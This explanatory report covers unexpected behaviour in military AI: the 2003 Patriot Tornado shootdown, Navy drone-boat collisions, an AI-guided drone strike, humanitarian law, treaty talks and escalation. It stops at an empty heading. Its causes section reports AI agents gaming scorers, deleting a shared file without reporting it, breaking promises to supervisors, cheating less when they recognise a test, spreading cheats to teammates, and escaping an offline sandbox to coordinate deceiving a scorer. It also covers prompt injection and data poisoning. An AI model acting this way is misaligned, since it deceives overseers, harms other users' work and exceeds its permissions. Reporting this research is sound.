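# Unexpected Behaviour of Military AI Systems: International Dialogue, Standards and Norms

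## What unexpected behaviour means in military AI, and who makes the rules

Unexpected behaviour in a military AI system is an action or output that its designers, its operators or an observing state did not anticipate, whether or not a component failed. The problem long predates current AI. On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, the computer of a US Army Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's crew fired in self-defence and killed both airmen.

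According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot computer recognised hostile missiles partly by their flight profile and partly by their failure to answer IFF ("identification friend or foe"), an automatic radio challenge. The programmed profile was broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its base fitted it. The aircraft's IFF gave no answer, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, had trained to trust the system, and followed their rules of engagement. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The British inquiry did not trace the error to a broken part in the Patriot. The lesson, according to a commentary on The Cove, an Australian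 Army website, is that "automatic systems will work within the parameters given to them".

### Three meanings of "unexpected"

An AI system can behave in ways its designers did not intend. During a US Navy test off California in July 2025, an autonomous drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix the software, a second drone boat rammed it and vaulted over its deck. Weeks earlier, another drone boat had suddenly accelerated while under tow and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision, reported that both incidents came from a mix of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. That explanation rests on one anonymous person with direct knowledge, and the Navy and both boat builders declined to comment. Whatever the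 cause, it is implausible that the designers intended one boat to ram another.

A system can also behave exactly as specified and still do something its operator does not anticipate. The Patriot is a clear example. Its designers did not want it to help kill allied aircrew, so in a loose sense the result was outside their intent too, but the computer applied the criteria they had given it. The operators were surprised because they had believed they were looking at a missile.

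Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, explains why this happens so readily with air defences. Automation has turned their operators from active controllers into supervisors. They have little to do until they must act within seconds, and they often cannot follow how the system reached its classification. Bode counts these difficulties among the factors in the shooting down of three airliners between 1988 and 2020 and in two friendly-fire cases during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

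According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, the user of a weapon that selects its own targets cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when and where. A commander who activates such a weapon therefore accepts a range of outcomes. Whether the actual strike is unexpected depends on how much of that range the commander had considered.

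Finally, another state may be unable to interpret a system's behaviour, even when the system did exactly what the side that launched it wanted. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used the Kargu-2 to attack militias without human supervision. The Kargu-2 is a loitering munition, a drone that hovers until it finds a target, then flies into it and explodes. Its Turkish manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator fully performs its missions. But Bode points out that STM had earlier advertised the drone as having both autonomous and manual modes. An outside government trying to work out whether a person had ordered a given strike would have had two incompatible accounts and no obvious way to choose between them.

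Physical evidence may not help much. A commentary in Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that drones that fly with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video feeds, which makes it hard to reconstruct an attack.

Wreckage sometimes shows investigators what an AI weapon was trained to attack. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flying towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two other people. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reports that Ukrainian officials and drone experts examined wreckage there and elsewhere in the city. They concluded that human operators had programmed the drone to reach that station and that software on board then selected the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The drones carried no antennas, which suggested that no pilot was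 steering them. Their Nvidia minicomputers held unencrypted data, so the Ukrainians could see the stored terrain images and the types of object the software had been trained to attack. These findings come from one side of a war, although Nvidia confirmed the make of the computer from photographs. Even with this unusually full record, it remained unclear why Russia had chosen such targets for what looked like a trial.

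### Three kinds of system

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Its sensors compare the surroundings with a "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle, and a match triggers the use of force. The ICRC stresses that such a weapon does not need AI. Landmines fit the definition, as do the rapid-fire guns that protect warships from incoming missiles. The definition excludes drones that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target a person has already picked.

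The Patriot of 2003 was not behaving as an autonomous weapon on this definition, because its crew decided to launch. (The British inquiry did list "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, but meant that the battery was working without a direct link to its headquarters while its communications equipment was still in transit.)

Most autonomous weapons in service attack only missiles, radars or warships, usually where no civilians are present, and a human supervisor can nearly always step in. The war in Ukraine is changing this. Both sides were already using drones in which AI handles only the "last mile" after a remote pilot has chosen the target, and both have now tested drones that make the final choice of target themselves. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, told Kramer that the Zaporizhzhia strike would be the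 first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

Decision-support systems analyse data or recommend targets and actions, while a person formally decides. The most prominent is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir supplies to the US military. It combines intelligence and other data streams for commanders and speeds up targeting. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that its user base grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September, a period that includes the US campaign against Iran. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credited Maven with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of that campaign, or roughly 340 a day. Stanley was promoting the system, and the figure doesn't show how many of those targets Maven proposed or how long anyone spent checking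 each one, but it gives a sense of how quickly people are now making these formal decisions.

General-purpose models are AI models, usually large language models, that companies build for many tasks and armed forces then adapt. The Pentagon offers them to its staff through a platform called GenAI.mil. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* that ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini there at the end of August 2026. By late September, more than two million people had used the platform in a single week, according to Graham (2026) in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

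Commercial models also run on the Pentagon's classified systems, and some run inside Maven. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's technology chief comparing how Maven's users rate ChatGPT and Grok with Anthropic's models, which the department was removing after a contract dispute. General-purpose models are therefore already hard to separate from decision-support systems. A model that helps an official with paperwork can also be part of a platform for choosing targets, and surprises that are trivial in paperwork may not be trivial in targeting.

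### What the law of war asks of an attacker

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. It applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon, though it has no general rules written for them. Three of its duties matter most here. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets them out most fully, and states that are not party to it, including the United States, accept their core as customary law.

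- Distinction: an attacker must tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.
- Proportionality: an attacker must not launch an attack if the civilian harm to be expected from it would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- Precautions in attack: those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that keep civilian harm to a minimum, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive.

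An enemy warship is a military objective by its nature, and a sensor can recognise one. A petrol station is ordinarily civilian and becomes a military objective only if, for example, an army is fuelling vehicles there and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Software that has learned the shape of a propane tank has no information about either condition. The ICRC argues more generally that identifying objects which become targets through their use depends on nuanced cues that generalised target profiles capture badly.

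All three duties also require some kind of forecast. An attacker has to know what the weapon will hit and estimate the harm, and must still be able to stop if circumstances change. Unexpected behaviour makes these duties harder to meet. On the ICRC's reading, a commander who activates an autonomous weapon must be satisfied in advance that every strike it could make would be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time that it is active. A person remains accountable for this legal judgement and cannot delegate it to a machine.

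### Binding rules, voluntary rules and habits

A norm is a shared standard of conduct, and norms on military AI differ a good deal in force.

A treaty binds the states that join it. A party that breaks it violates international law, and other parties can demand that it stop and make amends. Enforcement is often weak, but the treaty stays binding even after a change of government. States that stay out owe nothing under the treaty itself, which is why so much of the argument is about whether the major military powers would join.

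In a voluntary declaration, governments state what they intend to do. A government that ignores a declaration it signed breaks no law, though its reputation may suffer. Examples include the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, and the documents from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that the Netherlands and South Korea began in The Hague in 2023. Declarations are quicker to agree than treaties, partly because signing them creates no legal obligations.

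A confidence-building measure is a step, such as a notification or a hotline, intended to lower the risk of states misreading each other. It need not restrict any weapon. The term doesn't imply any particular legal force, since states can write such a measure into a binding agreement or simply adopt it as a practice.

Norms can also develop through practice, without formal agreement. Bode argues that decades of designing and using automated air defences have established a modest amount of human control as sufficient. On her account, states can publicly endorse human control while their procurement and training lower the standard for it.

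### Who is involved

Armed forces set the requirements, buy the systems, train the operators and decide where to use them. The Patriot case shows how much they control, since the inquiry listed the rules of engagement, the crew's training and the routing of aircraft among the contributory factors.

Developers build the software and models. Integrators combine components from several suppliers into something a military unit can use, as Palantir does when it runs another company's language model inside Maven. When something goes wrong, it can be unclear which of them is responsible. In the drone-boat tests, BlackSea and Saronic had each built one of the colliding vessels, L3Harris was among the firms supplying autonomy software, and a Pentagon innovation office had acquired technology for the trials. If the account given to Reuters is right, part of the trouble arose at the interface between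 different firms' products.

Some suppliers have no relationship with the user. The Zaporizhzhia drone contained an Nvidia minicomputer, which the company does not sell in Russia but which is available through resale markets (Ruberry, 2026, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*).

Governments increasingly accept that they cannot write workable rules without these companies. In *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, Afina summarises five regional consultations that the UN's disarmament research institute facilitated in 2025. Participants across the regions recognised that industry plays a decisive role through its design choices, data practices, testing and maintenance after delivery. Many states preferred to hold their own deliberations inside the United Nations rather than in outside initiatives such as REAIM.

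The main forum for treaty talks is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement with 128 parties. It is a framework to which states add protocols on particular weapons. One protocol bans blinding lasers, and states adopted it before armies widely used such lasers. Since 2017, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has met under the convention to discuss lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The GGE drafts proposals and makes recommendations, and has produced a text built around "human judgement and control". Only the parties can make decisions, which they do by consensus, so a single party can block one.

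In November 2026, for example, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report of the convention's Seventh Review Conference, as Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The parties settled for a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left the instrument's legal status open. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, also reports that they could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The headline of JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to both American and Russian opposition.

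Every UN member has a vote in the General Assembly and no state has a veto, so a large majority can pass a resolution over the objections of military powers, as it did on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024. Such resolutions can start a process or show where most governments stand, but they are recommendations and do not bind the states that voted against them.

The ICRC has no vote in either body. Its influence comes from its mandate to promote IHL and protect the victims of war, and from the legal papers it submits to the talks. It has also taken a position in the debate by calling on states to adopt new binding rules on autonomous weapons.

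## How military AI systems come to behave in ways nobody expected

The British inquiry into the Tornado that a Patriot battery destroyed in 2003 found no single cause, which the defence minister Ivor Caplin told Parliament was true of most aircraft accidents (Hansard, 2004). Unexpected behaviour by military AI also tends to have several causes. Six recur: conditions unlike the training data, enemy deception, objectives that a system satisfies in unintended ways, interaction among several automated systems, changes after an update or through learning in use, and people trusting the system too much. Any of these can be enough alone, but several coincided in the better-documented cases.

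### Conditions unlike the training data

Much of the recognition software in newer weapons learns from examples. Developers give it labelled images or radar returns and adjust it until its labels match theirs. In the field, it applies the patterns it has learned to its sensor data, and it will usually produce a label even for a scene that resembles nothing in the training data. The operator knows that the software scored well in tests, but may get no sign that those scores no longer apply.

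Researchers call this weakness brittleness. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko et al., 2025) describes it as an often rapid decline in performance outside the training data, sometimes caused by variations that a person would expect to be irrelevant. In one of its scenarios, a targeting model trained in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Fog can have a similar effect, according to *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025). That paper contrasts AI with mechanical systems, which typically fail in predictable and repeatable ways. A crew can learn the temperature at which an engine overheats much more easily than the conditions in which a recognition system fails, because those conditions may not correspond to anything the crew can see.

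Collecting more varied training data only partly solves this. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine a weapon whose developers train it on data from many climates but validate it only in temperate Europe. Each round of tuning fits the model more closely to the European trials, so its performance can fall in the tropics even though its training data included tropical scenes. These scenarios are illustrative. Brittleness is well documented in civilian AI, but armed forces seldom publish such failures, so it's hard to know how common they are in fielded weapons.

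The recogniser's alarms can also become less reliable when the share of military vehicles falls, even if the software and its error rates stay the same. Suppose it detects 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones. On a road where half of 10,000 passing vehicles are military, it raises 4,750 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so about 2% of its alarms are wrong. On a road where only one in fifty of the 10,000 vehicles is military, it raises 190 correct alarms and 196 false ones, so about 51% are wrong.

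| Military share of 10,000 vehicles | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,750 | 100 | 2% |
| 1 in 10 | 950 | 180 | 16% |
| 1 in 50 | 190 | 196 | 51% |
| 1 in 100 | 95 | 198 | 68% |

In general, if *d* is the share of military vehicles that the software detects, *f* the share of civilian vehicles that it wrongly flags and *p* the military share of the traffic, the proportion of alarms that are wrong is *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*]. Tests of the software measure *d* and *f*, but someone deciding whether to fire also needs *p*, which depends on the place and the day. Developers would have to cut *f* from 2% to about 0.04% to get back to 2% wrong alarms on the road with one military vehicle in fifty.

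An operator learns to rely on the alarm at a front line, where nearly every vehicle is military. When the unit moves to a city, half of the alarms are for civilian cars, but the operator has no reason to notice the change because the screen and the alarms look the same.

Something similar probably contributed to the loss of the Tornado, although the Patriot classified targets by programmed rules rather than rules learned from data. According to the Ministry of Defence summary, the inquiry concluded that the criteria for anti-radiation missiles should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq. Allied aircraft flying home over Kuwait must have far outnumbered such Iraqi missiles, so even rare misclassifications would make up a large share of the alarms.

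### Deception by an enemy

An enemy who knows what the software responds to can use that knowledge to mislead it. Browne and Bailey mention camouflage designed to defeat recognition software, and false or "poisoned" data that corrupts what a system learns. The software processes these inputs normally but returns the wrong answer. The trick need not fool a person, so an operator looking at the same scene may see nothing suspicious. Poisoning can also take place long before the system reaches a military unit.

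Captured equipment makes this easier. The list of target types that Ukrainian specialists read from the Zaporizhzhia drones would also be a good starting point for building decoys.

General-purpose models can be attacked through the text they process. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page, and a model that processes it may follow them as if its user had typed them. Software that uses such a model to summarise captured or foreign documents for intelligence staff is exposed to this attack because an enemy may have written the documents.

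Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of AI safety tests that the security firm launched on 1 December 2026, covers this kind of attack. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had a success rate of 94.3% over 15 attempts, while Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant.

Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people try to break models' safeguards. In November 2026, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the hardest model to break and 11.4% against the easiest. Even a 0.3% success rate matters, because an enemy can keep trying. If attempts were independent, a thousand of them at that rate would give about a 95% chance of at least one success. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent and an enemy in wartime may not find out which ones worked.

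### Objectives satisfied in unintended ways

Designers have to turn what they want into something a machine can measure, such as a score or a test that the output must pass. Training then favours whatever raises the measure. When the measure doesn't fully match the real goal, the system can score well without achieving that goal, and the operator is surprised because the output looked like success. Researchers call this reward hacking or cheating, though neither term need imply intention.

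Browne and Bailey describe a hypothetical AI-controlled loitering munition that "creatively" seeks targets outside its authorisation. There is now a lot of public evidence of such behaviour, but almost all of it comes from general-purpose models doing civilian tasks.

Gray Swan's cheating test runs AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, repeating each variant five times. A run counts as cheating if the agent tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose or crosses a boundary it should have respected. Faisal describes a run in which an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

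The score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over the 25 scenarios, and it varied widely across the 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%. xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash were at the high end, with 50.9% and 62.8%. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so small differences in rank mean little. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

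*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested whether telling models not to cheat would stop them, using 22 models and 23 cybersecurity tasks. The strictest instruction, which listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the instruction increased cheating in four models, so a commander cannot assume that a clear order will prevent it.

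A related worry is that a model may behave well only because good behaviour scores well. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's attempts, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to do what they want looks the same as one that tries to score well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to tell the two apart.

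Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, graders reward one coding style and users prefer another. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The researchers gave both copies the same programming tasks and subtracted how often the second copy used a given style from how often the first did. A large gap means that the model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about the grader. The researchers also paired the grader with the developer's leadership and with a fictional EU regulation instead of users.

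Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training, while gaps between the other authorities stayed comparatively flat. In one honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and could then finish its task only by using it. In the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents had described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% if they had described one that rewards honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%.

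### How far the civilian results carry over

The percentages do not carry over to military use. None of these tests used military tasks or models configured for military use, and the o3 snapshots were research versions without the safety training that OpenAI gives its products. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input, because the same model may show it on one kind of task and not on another.

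The mechanism is more likely to carry over to military systems. Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) argues for taking it seriously elsewhere. Faisal cites some support for this in research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. The commercial models on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform come from the same developers as several of the models Gray Swan tested, though the versions may differ.

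How worrying the test results are depends on the system's job. An agent that works through a backlog of maintenance reports is doing something close to the tasks in the tests, and could clear the backlog without any vehicles being repaired. Recommending targets from video is less like those tasks. A small recogniser on board a drone carries out no multi-step task and has no grader in the field, so a cheating rate is meaningless for it. But it can still have the broader fault of learning a stand-in for what it is meant to detect. Højmark and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray instead of the signs of disease.

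Test results can also misrepresent how a model behaves in ordinary use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher writing as peralice added one line to a task, stating that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed (57% to 53%). The work took a couple of days and used one artificial environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a low cheating rate on a recognisable test may understate how often a model cheats in ordinary use. Tests can also overstate cheating, since they presumably offer more opportunities for it than ordinary use does.

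Evidence from ordinary use doesn't show how often AI agents misbehave. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild has collected 3,607 public complaints about them. An AI classifier labelled 217 of the complaints as reward hacking and 622 as destructive actions. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people rarely post about an agent that worked properly.

### Interaction among automated systems

Two systems can each do roughly what their makers intended and still fail when used together. The output of one becomes the input of the other, and often nobody has tested that combination under the conditions in which it is used.

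A July 2025 collision between two of the US Navy's drone boats looks like an example. The Maritime Executive (2025) describes a video in which the moving boat came in at high speed, hit a wave, rode over the stalled boat and appeared to continue on its course. If the moving boat had any information about the stalled one, that information seems not to have affected its steering.

The anonymous source told Reuters that the cause lay partly in the link between onboard and external software. If so, each firm could have tested its own product without finding the problem. According to two people cited by Reuters, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit later paused a contract worth close to $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product, and the pause does not show that its software caused the collision.

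After the earlier capsizing, the Navy cut the test short and urgently asked the Coast Guard and harbour patrol for help, according to a DefenseScoop report in the AI Incident Database.

In another failure, in May 2025, the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats when they rejected their inputs and automatically idled. The boats ran on Lattice, autonomy software from the American company Anduril. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a hostile blog post that quotes the Wall Street Journal's reporting, says that the drifting boats became a potential hazard to other vessels and that personnel worked through the night to tow them ashore. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. In a follow-up report, sailors complained that company representatives had misguided the military.

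Idling is a sensible response for one boat that receives input it cannot use, but thirty boats running the same software can all idle at once and become an obstruction.

Agents built on general-purpose models can also pick up behaviour from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, based on six leading models, that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Rejecting the cheat was a weak defence, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had turned it down. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

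Vaid's result applies to teams of agents that share written work, such as several models preparing parts of one operational plan, but has little relevance to a drone swarm whose members exchange only positions. For planning teams, it undermines the natural assumption that several agents checking one another's work amount to several independent checks.

Something comparable has already happened outside an experiment. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their offline environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

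Rival states cannot test their systems together beforehand, as the Navy could have done with its boats. This is one reason researchers run crisis simulations.

### Changes after an update or through learning in use

A supplier can replace a model overnight without changing the interface. The same inputs then produce different outputs. Operators judge when to rely on the system mainly from experience, but their experience is with the old version. Browne and Bailey warn that a system that was ready at deployment can become unready through retraining or gradual drift.

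Buyers cannot assume that a newer model is safer than its predecessors. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs, and its successor, Opus 5.5, cheated in 4.1%. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models in simulated cybersecurity tests.

The Pentagon's replacement of Anthropic's models on its classified systems is a larger change of the same sort, because the new models come from different companies and were trained differently. Staff who had learned where the old models tended to go wrong now have to learn where the new ones do.

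Some systems keep learning after deployment. Initially identical copies can come to behave differently as they meet different conditions, and an enemy may be able to influence what they learn. Most neural networks stay fixed between updates, but their performance can still deteriorate as vehicles, camouflage and tactics change. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that models that advise commanders may drift in ways operators cannot detect.

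Freezing the software therefore does not solve the problem. Browne and Bailey want procedures for retraining models as adversaries adapt, but each retraining can introduce new unexpected behaviour. Armed forces have to choose between a model that is slowly going out of date and one that their operators do not yet know.

### Human over-trust

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. It seldom causes the first error, but it makes people less likely to catch one. An ordinary software mistake can then lead to a death that nobody expected, because everyone assumed a person was checking the output.

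According to the Ministry of Defence, a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles in March 2003 when a false missile symbol appeared on its radar. The crew checked with an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge but received no reply.

That silence would have looked like confirmation, but it was already one of the computer's criteria, so it would have added no new evidence. A check that relies on the machine's own inputs adds much less safety than it seems to.

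A few days after the Tornado was lost, in early April 2003, a Patriot also killed the US Navy pilot Nathan White, who according to The Register (2004) was returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The British inquiry covered only the Tornado, so its findings can't simply be applied to White's death. Still, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft within a fortnight, which is hard to explain entirely by one crew's bad luck.

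Telling operators to be more sceptical would not solve the problem, because people also under-trust automation and reject good advice, as Browne and Bailey point out. In the vehicle example, a crew used to false alarms on the civilian road may dismiss a real one, while a crew fresh from the front line may believe every alarm. The right level of trust changes with the conditions, and the display may not show that they have changed.

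Operators can also wrongly infer from a system's reliability that it will act ethically. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, draws on psychological research that separates trust in performance (capability and reliability) from moral trust (sincerity and ethics). Wood notes that a system might very reliably find enemy vehicles and guide weapons into them without taking account of nearby civilians. An operator who has watched it hit the right vehicle a hundred times may start to assume, especially under time pressure, that it would not have struck if a bus had been alongside.

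### Whether opacity makes surprises unavoidable

Some writers argue that AI is inherently somewhat unpredictable. Wood adopts a definition of artificial intelligence as the capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". A system that works this way is always likely to remain somewhat unpredictable and opaque. Browne and Bailey reach a similar conclusion on engineering grounds. A neural network may contain millions of parameters, which can make it practically impossible to trace how an input leads to an output, and even thorough testing leaves unknowns.

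The conclusion is right but modest, because "some" unpredictability could mean one odd output in ten or one in ten million, and the argument doesn't show which. Opacity and unpredictability are also different properties. Anyone with access could have read the Patriot's criteria, yet they produced a result that nobody at the battery expected. People can also forecast fairly accurately the error rate of a network they can't interpret, provided that conditions stay like those in which they measured it. Being able to see inside a system would help engineers find faults such as the one in the hospital-recognising classifier, but it would not reduce the false-alarm problem, which comes from the traffic.

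Wood responds to the worry about opacity by arguing that people already rely on agents whose reasoning they cannot inspect, in war as elsewhere. A dog handler, for example, trains with the dog, learns how it behaves and what confuses it, and remains responsible for what happens. Wood proposes that users of opaque military AI likewise think of themselves as handlers, which would also make clear who is responsible for the outcome. He offers the analogy as a starting point and accepts that parts of it do not fit.

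The reply counters the claim that opacity by itself makes reliance irresponsible. It does not settle whether relying on present systems is justified, because the causes above tend to remove the grounds for a handler's confidence in a dog. The handler works with the same dog from week to week, but a supplier can replace a model overnight. Thirty boats running the same software can all stop together, whereas one dog's mistake does not spread to other dogs. People also have a fair idea of what distracts a dog, while a recogniser can fail because of a detail that no person would think relevant.

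Applying the analogy would require armed forces to give handlers long practice with a particular version of a system, in conditions like those in which they will use it, and more practice after every significant update. That is feasible for a missile battery, but it's hard to see how it could work for a general-purpose platform as widely used as GenAI.mil.

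## How a malfunction can turn into a crisis between states

Civilian AI has most of the same faults as military AI. When an object-recognition system in a warehouse mistakes one object for another, the usual result is a misplaced box. If the same mistake makes a weapon fire near a disputed border, two governments may end up in a fight that neither wanted. This is called inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows through acts that the states responsible did not intend or did not expect to be provocative.

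### Why the same fault matters more in defence

A weapon's mistakes can kill people, and deaths cannot be reversed the way a bank can refund a mistaken payment. Unlike most makers of warehouse robots, military designers also have to account for an opponent who is trying to make the system fail, for example with decoys or poisoned data.

Secrecy increases the risk that a malfunction will lead to a crisis. Civil aviation authorities publish accident reports, so airlines can learn from each other's crashes. Armed forces reasonably classify their failure rates and rules of engagement because an enemy could exploit them, but this leaves rivals with little idea of how often each other's systems malfunction.

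People may also have very little time to intervene. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), discusses "hyperwar", in which combat moves faster than people can follow. A friendly-fire incident or other small accident could then escalate before anyone intervened. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares this to a flash crash, when trading algorithms react to one another and prices collapse within minutes. A stock exchange can halt trading and cancel some of the trades, but no one has that authority over the armed forces of two states.

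Copies of the same software can fail together, as the US Navy's thirty drone boats did when they all idled at once. When a tired sentry fires by mistake, the error is limited to one person. If a shared fault made thirty armed boats fire, it would look like a coordinated attack.

Finally, other states have to guess whether the act was deliberate, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats as a basic problem with military errors. By contrast, when a self-driving taxi hits someone's car, the owner doesn't usually wonder whether the taxi company did it on purpose.

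CNAS is particularly concerned about places where rival forces already meet, such as the South China Sea or the border between India and Pakistan. By 2021, drones had already featured in escalatory incidents in several of these places. A soldier can follow an instruction like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". An autonomous system follows its programming even when the programming no longer suits the situation, so leaders who deploy one in a crisis give up some of their ability to change course. General-purpose models have since become much better at interpreting broad instructions, but the small recognition models on many drones cannot interpret them at all.

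The same report warns that armed forces may cut testing short for fear of falling behind. The pressure to do so tends to be highest just before and during wars, when other states are also most inclined to assume the worst.

### From the first shot to retaliation

Suppose two states claim the same reef and one of them guards it with armed autonomous boats. A coastguard cutter from the other state comes close and swings its water cannon round. The nearest boat's recognition system classifies the water cannon as a gun about to fire. The boat's rules allow it to shoot in self-defence, so it shoots and kills eight of the cutter's crew.

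The cutter's captain reports an unprovoked attack. Meanwhile, the boat sends its headquarters a record of a hostile vessel preparing to fire and of the boat's response. The record contains the recogniser's mistake, so the officers reading it have some reason to think the cutter was the aggressor. Each government now believes the other started the confrontation.

The boat's owners don't yet know whether it malfunctioned, and finding out means examining a contractor's software, which could take weeks. They could announce at once that something may have gone wrong, but that would expose a weakness in every boat of that type. So they keep quiet for a day and, as a precaution, put the rest of the fleet on alert. The other government hears no explanation and sees more boats leaving harbour, both of which are consistent with a planned attack.

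It decides not to wait, and one of its warships sinks the boat at the reef. Other boats nearby, running the same software under the same rules, fire on the warship. This time the software is right to classify the warship as attacking, so the fighting no longer depends on the fault. Engineers may discover a week later that the software misclassified the water cannon, but by then both countries have deaths to answer for, and at least one government has deliberately ordered an attack.

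People chose the silence, the alert and the retaliation in this story; no AI decided to start a conflict. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise argues that escalation can come from interactions among automated systems, human decisions, incomplete information and pressure to respond. Better software is therefore only one way to prevent such a crisis. It might also have been stopped if the owners had called promptly or the other side had waited a day.

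### Estimating intent

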